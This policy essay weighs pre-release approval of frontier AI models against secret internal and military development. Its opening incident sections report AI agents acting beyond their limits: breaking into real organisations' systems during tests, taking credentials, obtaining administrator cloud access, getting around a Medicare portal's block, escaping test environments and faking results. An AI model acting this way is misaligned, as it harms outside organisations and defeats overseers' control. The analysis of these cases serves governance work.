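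OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw one using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. The alert came the day after OpenAI began GPT-5.6's restricted launch. Officials were then involved in choosing who could use the model, while the trouble was developing inside OpenAI's test environment.

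The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets and eventually had administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. This part of the incident comes closest to the theft and loss of control that METR warned about, because a system with such access might be able to copy weights or interfere with monitoring. There is no sign that these agents tried to take their own weights.

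A regulator deciding whether to approve a model would want this kind of test, because evaluators have to switch off a model's safeguards and try to get its best performance to learn how dangerous it could be in the wrong hands. A rule that required more of these tests without setting security standards for them could lead to more break-ins. The extra risk might be small, because developers already run such tests for their own purposes, but several companies lost control of them in 2026.

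### Three organisations that Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

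SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the systems were real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and was downloaded 15 times. The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, so it would never have come before a regulator. Anthropic ran all three without their usual safeguards.

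Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a regulator who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 65% chance of seeing none. The rate is only a rough guide, because many of the runs presumably had no route to the internet. A model with open internet access might break in much more often.

Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. So the public knows about these incidents mainly because Anthropic checked for them after OpenAI had a worse one. OpenAI's incident was itself first disclosed by its victim. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

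Other developers found similar cases. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Google was at least the fourth developer to admit such a breach in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That total includes both serious break-ins and ordinary cheating. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

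### The Medicare files

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was gathering information on public spending on medicines when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some files. The agent got around the block and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

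OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

It is unclear at what stage this happened. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers to questions about Australia, which sounds like training or testing, though staff could have been using an agent for research. If the work was internal, for any of these purposes, requiring approval before release would not have stopped it. If the agent was running on a model already on sale, approval might have helped, but only if evaluators had tested how it behaved when a website refused a request. That situation is fairly ordinary, and much easier to anticipate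 than an organised attack by hundreds of agents.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The spies used a product on sale to the public, so this is the kind of misuse that approval before release is meant to prevent.

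A regulator could have prevented the spies' misuse of the model by refusing to approve it, or by insisting on safeguards that they could not get past. But the regulator would have had to foresee the danger, and Anthropic's own tests before release had not led the company to hold the model back. A regulator might be more cautious than a company with a product to sell, but if it used similar tests and a similar standard, it would probably have approved the same model.

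Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and closed the accounts involved. It could do this because Claude ran on computers the company controlled. The case therefore supports continued monitoring of a hosted service at least as much as it supports a check at launch.

### How far ahead unpublished models can be

Unpublished models matter more if they are much more capable than anything the public has. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and used much of that time for safety work. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

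The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast models are improving. Stix and colleagues measure improvement by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much less training compute developers need to reach the same performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of *k* each year, a lead of *t* years is worth a factor of *k<sup>t</sup>*. They take *k* = 3 as the normal rate, so a six-month lead would be worth 3<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.7. They then suppose that using AI for research raises *k* to 9, in which case the same lead would be worth a factor of 3, and the company would make a normal year's progress in six months.

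They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because the improvements multiply, it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean *k* = 27, and a normal year's progress would take four months. The distinction is useful because Anthropic has looked for such a doubling in its own research and reported finding no sustained one.

Alongside that finding, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason to treat them with care.

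The two results are more compatible than they may seem. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace in this way, the company would have to automate at least half of the work. This calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, some tasks run in parallel, and experiments, however quickly designed, have to wait for chips. Still, it shows why AI can do a quarter of a company's research without causing the rapid acceleration that Apollo's scenarios depend on.

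Forecasts of this kind have also been too early before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, 14 months later, AI wrote just over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to the company. The change was still enormous, and nearly all of it happened where a publication rule would not apply.

In October 2026 OpenAI gave the public an unusual view of an unreleased model by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts the model had produced. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians could judge the proofs, but outsiders could not test what else the model could do. A law on publishing models might not apply to a company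 that publishes only what its model has written.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows what might happen after a regulator refuses to approve a model. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A cautious regulator might have made the same decision. But OpenAI reportedly still meant to use the model in further training, and a regulator with power only over publication could not have objected, even though the fault would matter just as much inside the company.

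### Dangers that begin at release

Customers, on the other hand, cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime, or from learning on a large scale how to make weapons of mass destruction.

Far more people can use a model after publication than before. Suppose one person in a million would try to use a model to cause mass harm. A company with 5,000 employees would have a 0.5% chance of employing one, while a service with 500 million users would have about 500. Staff may have more access and fewer safeguards, and people who steal a model aren't a random sample of the population, so the comparison doesn't settle which group is more dangerous. But for any harm that an ordinary person could do with a model's help, such as making a biological weapon, publication multiplies the number of people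 who might try.

Requiring approval could also affect how models are trained. If a regulator refused models that broke out of test environments, developers would have a commercial reason not to reward that behaviour in training. This would help with models meant for sale, and perhaps with prototypes trained by the same methods. It would do less for a model that a company built only for its own research.

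A check at release will miss some dangers that appear later. The Centre for Future Generations points out that giving a model new tools, or training it further, can produce abilities it lacked when evaluators tested it. A developer that hosts its model can respond by changing or withdrawing it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody could notice a spying campaign like the one in 2025 or close the accounts behind it. Researchers have shown that further training can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200, so anyone who downloads a dangerous model can probably get the unprotected version as well. A regulator that wanted to keep such a model from people who would misuse it would have to act before the developer put the weights online.

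## Would companies keep their systems secret rather than submit them?

If a rule requires approval only before publication, a company can legally keep a model secret by never publishing it. Critics who expect approval to drive development into secrecy are often describing this legal choice, although the phrase makes it sound closer to a crime.

Concealment becomes an issue only when the law also covers training or internal deployment. A developer that has to report its internal models, and doesn't want to, must deceive someone. Congress may be moving towards rules of this kind. Representative Trahan is reworking her FRONTIER Act, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building its own successors, and submit it to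 audits. A developer could do this privately for years without breaking a publication rule, but under the reworked bill it would have to disclose the work or break the law.

### What a company gains by withholding or concealing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is worth $10 billion to its developer over the six months before a better one replaces it. One company earns mainly from sales and gets a quarter of that value from internal use. Another gains mainly from its own research and gets three-quarters from internal use. Review takes one month and four in five applications succeed, so an applicant can expect to keep two-thirds (4/5 × 5/6) of the value that depends on approval.

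| | Company that lives on sales | Company that gains from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Value of internal use | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Publication rule: extra value from submitting | $5.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Rule that also covers internal use: value if it obeys | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Same rule: value if it conceals and nobody finds out | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gain from concealing | −$4.2 billion | $0.8 billion |

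Under a publication rule, both companies keep the value of using their systems internally, whatever the regulator decides. Each should therefore apply if its expected sales are worth more than the application costs. An application would cost far less than $1.7 billion, so both should submit.

The answer can change if applying puts internal use at risk. By applying, a company tells the regulator that the model exists and may also disclose alarming test results. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the regulator would respond by stopping internal use, perhaps under an emergency power. The research company would then face an expected loss of $1.9 billion for a gain of $1.7 billion, so it would do better to withhold the model. The sales company would face an expected loss of about $0.6 billion for a gain of $5 billion, so it would still apply. A regulator that can act against internal use but learns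 about models only from applications therefore gives the companies with the most valuable internal models a reason not to apply.

Now suppose that internal use also needs approval. A company that conceals its model can still use it but can't sell it, since a sale would reveal that it exists. Let *G* be the gain from concealing instead of obeying, *q* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, and *F* everything it would then lose. Concealment pays if:

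*G* > *q* × *F*

The sales company would lose $4.2 billion by concealing its model even if nobody found out. The research company would gain about $0.8 billion, so its choice depends on the penalty. At $10 million a day, the maximum in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting six months would cost $1.8 billion. Concealment would then pay if *q* were below about 46%. Losing the right to sell its other products would hurt a large developer more. A month without sales would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $5.4 billion, so concealment would pay only if *q* were below about 15%.

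A strict regulator makes concealment more tempting. If only 30% of applications succeeded, obeying would be worth $2.5 billion to either company. The sales company would break even by concealing its model, and the research company would gain $5 billion. Even the threat of losing a month's sales would then deter the research company only if it thought punishment was at least 93% likely.

Export law gives some idea of how large penalties are in practice. In February 2026 the US government announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of it to China (Fortune, 2026). The fine was twice the sale price, but a seller that keeps a quarter of the price as profit would still make money on average from illegal shipments if the chance of punishment were below one in eight.

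Governments can also reward companies for being open. Stix and colleagues suggest that developers could give the government information about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and help with security. This would reduce *G*, because a company that concealed its models would not get these benefits, which could matter more than a fine to a developer short of electricity.

### How secret the laboratories already are

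American developers were already withholding a lot of information about their models before their government restricted any release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 to 40, close to its 2023 level of 37.

The actual changes were smaller than the changes in the scores. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and Alibaba. The scores had risen earlier in large part because the researchers asked companies for reports, which revealed facts that had not been public.

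Some of the decline doesn't depend on the scoring, though. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached sent in a report. A year later, only 7 of 23 did. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for describing the data, labour and computing behind their models. Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as an advantage over rivals. They also think reporting a model's risks could expose a company to more lawsuits. Developers would have these reasons for secrecy even if no regulator existed.

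Secrecy isn't inevitable. IBM scored 95, with full marks for disclosing the resources behind its model, though it competes less directly at the frontier and probably has less to lose. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice also scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. More open companies may have been more willing to sign, but this is some evidence against the idea that regulation in general makes developers secretive.

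Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, covers more models and describes the same trend. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training times of several of their largest models.

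Lawsuits and competition already push developers to publish less, so a further drop in 2027 wouldn't by itself be good evidence against requiring approval. The two indices also don't measure the secrecy critics fear, because they record what companies disclose about models they have mostly released and can't count models that nobody has announced. If requiring approval encouraged companies to withhold models, the delay between building a model and announcing it would probably grow, but neither index tracks this.

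A company can also share a great deal with a regulator that it keeps from the public. Drug makers give the FDA manufacturing details that they would not show a competitor, and the law protects those trade secrets. An approval rule could therefore leave officials much better informed about frontier models even if developers published less.

### What gives a large project away

Frontier developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips, large buildings to hold them and a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. It also cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. The number has surely grown, but inspectors could still check a list of that size one site at a time.

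*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but are less dependable for smaller sites. It also describes Epoch AI's effort to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips using mostly public information. Epoch linked 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It matched only 15% to particular buildings, though it looked only for the largest ones. A government with access to sales records and permits could presumably do better.

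These percentages measure how well outsiders can find hardware, not the chance of catching a company that breaks the law. An established developer has no need to hide its hardware. It could train an unreported model on chips it bought openly, in a publicly known data centre, and the building would look the same from outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could detect forbidden work if they had continuous access to the chips and could rerun some of the work a company reported. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside the commercial and legal objections, which would be considerable. They also expect hidden sites to become much harder to find as developers need less computing power to build a dangerous model.

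A regulator could look for implausible spending in a company's accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. Investors also make secrecy harder. A developer that raises billions of dollars has to tell its investors roughly what the money is for, and lying about it is fraud. If it keeps its best model secret from them, it can't use the model to attract more money.

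Employees can reveal what the chips are being used for. No law on internal models has been in force long enough to show how often they would, but the chance of a report should rise with the number of people who know about a project. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting an unlawful project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% for 200 people and 26% for 30.

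A 26% chance of a leak would deter the research company in the earlier example if it stood to lose a month's sales, but not if it faced only the $1.8 billion fine. If whistleblower protection raised each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 3%, the chance of a leak from a staff of 30 would rise to 60%. However, staff don't decide independently. They may all own shares in the company and believe in what it is doing, which would make a leak less likely than calculated here.

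Companies would also find it hard to replace staff who refuse to take part. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, argues in a discussion of covert projects that few people know how to build frontier models and that social pressure would discourage many of them from joining an illegal project.

### The two-year Megaspeed inquiry

Export controls have already tested how well a government can track AI chips after they are sold. NextShark reports in *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Alibaba says its own unit never diverted any chips, and prosecutors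 have charged nobody at Megaspeed.

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, as The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. By December, Tom's Hardware had described a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of its declared data centres.

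The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the decision came after a scandal about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and after lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary complained about the delay. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025.

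The New York Times reported, in coverage that Lau and colleagues cite, that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an investigation into the delay.

Chip tracking partly worked in this case. Officials noticed something wrong fairly early, which suggests that purchases on this scale stand out. But two years later, the government has still not shown publicly where the chips went. An unreported model should be harder to trace than chips, because it is a file rather than a physical object that inspectors can count.

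The case also shows why a company may care less about whether someone notices than about whether the authorities then act. If there is a 26% chance that an employee reports an unlawful model, and officials punish half of the cases reported to them, *q* is 13%. The research company would gain from concealment, because *q* is below its 15% threshold. Delay weakens the deterrent further, since a two-year inquiry would span the useful lives of four successive models if each is useful for six months.

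Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that since 19 November the government has required licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, although American companies' own data centres there are exempt. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Chris McGuire points out that the blacklisting lacks the usual footnote covering goods made abroad, but a Commerce spokesman replies that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever it was made.

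These measures may make it harder for chips to disappear, but they would not reveal what an American developer was doing with chips it had declared.

### Why secret training might be less safe

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, guesses that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after first having it. He expects them to hide artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop.

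Kokotajlo's main worry is that too few people would check a system developed in secret. Perhaps a few dozen would be responsible for finding out whether it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and have reasons to believe that all was well, and security rules would keep out most of the experts who might disagree. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a system with the wrong goals that its developers believe is safe. Even if they were right, a tiny group would still hold unprecedented power.

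He expects companies to tell the president about their projects, since the president could help them with security and would then be on their side if an employee spoke out. The projects would be secret from the public and most of Congress but known to part of the government. An approval rule would be little help if the officials who ran it reported to the same president.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would intensify competition. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals would race about as hard as they could either way, and the Chinese government would use spies to learn what was happening. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

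He wants companies to publish their safety cases and what their internal systems can do, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He does not want them to publish the weights of their most advanced models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety. That range is so wide that it amounts to a guess, but an increase is hard to dispute when only a few dozen people do the checking now. He accepts that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and says he isn't confident in his conclusions.

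### Why knowing about rivals might be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal version of Kokotajlo's earlier view. In its mathematical model of a race, teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's progress.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

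A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium).

Armstrong and colleagues work out the chance of disaster for three levels of knowledge. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

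| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. When *μ* is high, ability matters more and weak teams seldom win, so disaster is less likely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever its closest rival is near, however strong the leader is. Keeping capabilities private lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 33% in the first column, but raises it from 67% to 78% in the second, where ability matters less and weak teams often win.

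The safest case is when teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who didn't know how hard the problem was. It poorly describes a company in 2026 that has tested its own model, so the relevant comparison for secrecy is between the lower two rows.

The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that only the winner's safety matters. Real companies release new systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. In the model, each team knows exactly how safe its system is because it chooses *s* directly. Kokotajlo worries about developers who think their systems are safe when they are not. The model has no outsiders who could correct such a mistake, so it leaves out the main benefit he expects from openness.

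The two arguments conflict most directly over whether companies should publish what their internal models can do. Kokotajlo thinks they should, while the argument in the first column suggests that publishing this could make a close race more dangerous. Much depends on whether he is right that rivals already know enough to race at full speed. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones by Epoch's figures, so the leading companies can at least assume that somebody is close.

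A regulator that examined models in confidence could provide some of the scrutiny Kokotajlo wants without telling rivals who was ahead. It would need enough reviewers, and enough independence from the developers and the president, to catch mistakes that a few dozen insiders had missed. Confidential review might also make it harder for companies to agree to slow down together, because they would be reluctant to hold back if they couldn't see whether their rivals were doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

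## Would armed forces build such systems out of regulators' sight?

A company that hides a model gives up sales and may have to deceive its investors. An army has no customers, gets its money from the state and can lawfully imprison people who reveal its secrets. The incentives that would lead most companies to submit their models therefore do little to restrain a military programme.

Critics who say that armed forces would carry on out of sight may be making any of three claims:

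- A government that regulated companies would exempt its own military.
- The military could build frontier models without commercial developers.
- A rival state would keep building in secret, whatever it had agreed to.

### What the exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor runs them. The word "exclusively" keeps this exemption fairly narrow. According to the Act's preamble, the rules still cover a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, and a military system later put to civilian use, even temporarily. The exemption also refers to AI systems, not the general-purpose models underneath them, so a company that sells a frontier model in Europe apparently keeps its duties for that model when an army builds on it.

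American federal rules on AI also treat military systems separately. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, left them to a national security memorandum. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions on agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems. Neither document was a licensing law, but they suggest that Congress might treat military systems separately if it wrote one.

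Congress could exempt the military by accident. American courts presume that a law about a "person" doesn't bind the federal government, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). A law that required any "person" to seek approval would probably not cover a model that a government agency had trained itself.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills on military AI in June 2026. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, they aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the armed forces and to protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. Congress has passed neither bill, and their stated aims concern how the military uses AI rather than which models it may build.

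Military systems exempt from civilian approval may still need approval from defense officials. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required senior officials to review and approve many such weapons before formal development and again before the military fielded them. But these officials belonged to the department that wanted the weapons, and the directive addressed weapons rather than general-purpose models.

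In the American review of 2026, the reviewer is itself part of the military. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June order covers, belongs to the defence department. The agency breaks into foreign computer networks as well as helping to protect American ones, so it may want to use the abilities it is assessing. The American military is therefore less likely to work unseen by any regulator, but the regulator is more likely to have its own reasons not to object.

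### Who has the chips and the staff

Companies own most of the computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 machines and found that companies' share of their total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and they could not have counted secret machines.

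Koopmanschap and Barten report newer figures from Epoch AI, in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips have no identified owner. Most of these probably belong to smaller companies. But a secret military project with 100,000 chips would need only about 2% of them, so the figures can't rule one out.

Governments own some very large computers. El Capitan, which the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 specialised chips and roughly 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. If El Capitan did nothing but train a model, at a third of its theoretical speed, it would take about 16 days to match the training compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Matching the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, would take over a year.

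A rich government could buy a bigger supercomputer than Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. The newest American aircraft carrier cost about $13 billion. Hiring people who know how to train a frontier model would be harder, because there are few of them and companies pay them very well.

Some governments have openly funded AI training. Switzerland's public universities trained a language model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. A standard rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text, puts its training compute at about a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released two and a half years earlier. Apertus's makers wanted an open model that respected copyright and privacy, so it is a poor guide to what an army could do with more money.

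Most publicly known military AI projects start from models trained by companies. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool from Meta's open-weight Llama model. These examples suggest that adapting a commercial model is easier than training one from scratch. They can't show whether some government is also training a frontier model in secret, because a project that stayed secret would not be among them.

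### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon used Claude in its own systems under a contract that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from a later court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

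The government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court struck down one designation in August, partly because it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

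The appeals court's reasoning depended on who controls a model after the military buys it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version, Claude Gov, once it was in use. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the legal test depended on its actions rather than its motives.

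The Pentagon probably would not have fought over two contract terms if it had an equally good model of its own. In October, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos as a sign of what it would lose by excluding the company. They were arguing for one side, but that interest suggests the Pentagon has not built anything better itself.

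The Pentagon still had ways to pressure Anthropic. The ruling lets it bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which could cost Anthropic more than the original contract was worth. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president make companies prioritise defence orders, though it is much less clear that he could use it to make a company train a model it didn't want to train.

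This pressure could work against an approval rule. A civilian regulator might require safeguards that the Pentagon then treated as a supply chain risk. The former officials warned that developers would be reluctant to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any it disliked. A developer could train separate civilian and military versions, but the regulator would then learn little about the military version from testing the civilian one.

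Lawmakers would also have to decide whether delivering a model to the Pentagon counts as publication. Because the model leaves the developer, delivery would count unless the law exempted it. Congress would probably exempt deliveries for classified work. A developer could then supply a model to the military without civilian approval, but would still need approval before selling the same model to anyone else.

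The dispute may also encourage armed forces to rely less on companies. A military that fears a supplier's updates could demand a copy of the model's weights to run on its own computers, which would be far cheaper than training a model. It could also use a model with open weights.

### What one government could learn about another

A government can check a rival's published models by using them. To find out about unpublished ones, it needs the rival's cooperation or good spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work into checking what a country declares and looking for computing that it has not declared. Inspectors would have to account for the use of every known data centre and also make sure that there were no hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely independent methods:

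| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A record of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; chip suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Devices on the network between chips | Data that doesn't match the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing beyond what the operator declared | Needs new equipment and separate trusted computers |
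| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites or false declarations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Hard for third parties to check |

Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and spies with fairly little preparation, but whistleblowers are scarcer in military projects because soldiers and cleared scientists face prison for talking. Sensors don't rely on informants, but an army would have to let foreign inspectors install them in its most secret buildings. Projects could also probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller ones would escape detection even if every method worked.

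Governments can gather some evidence of secret projects without on-site inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a rule from the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. Each side would monitor the other with its own satellites and signals collection, and would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The draft's discussion also cites American laws that offered residence to defectors and, in 1992, up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Leaving a country might make people more willing to report a secret project there.

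Power use and cooling reveal large data centres, but a navy might be able to hide the power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts. That would be enough to run 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips without drawing on the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a state could feasibly hide computing under the sea at the scale of frontier training, and that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect it.

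More efficient chips will make data centres easier to hide. Computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, chips released five and a half years after the H100 could do the work of 100,000 H100s on less than 10 megawatts, which is about the level at which satellites stop detecting data centres reliably. Frontier models may need far more computing by then, but a state could train a model as dangerous as today's in a much smaller building.

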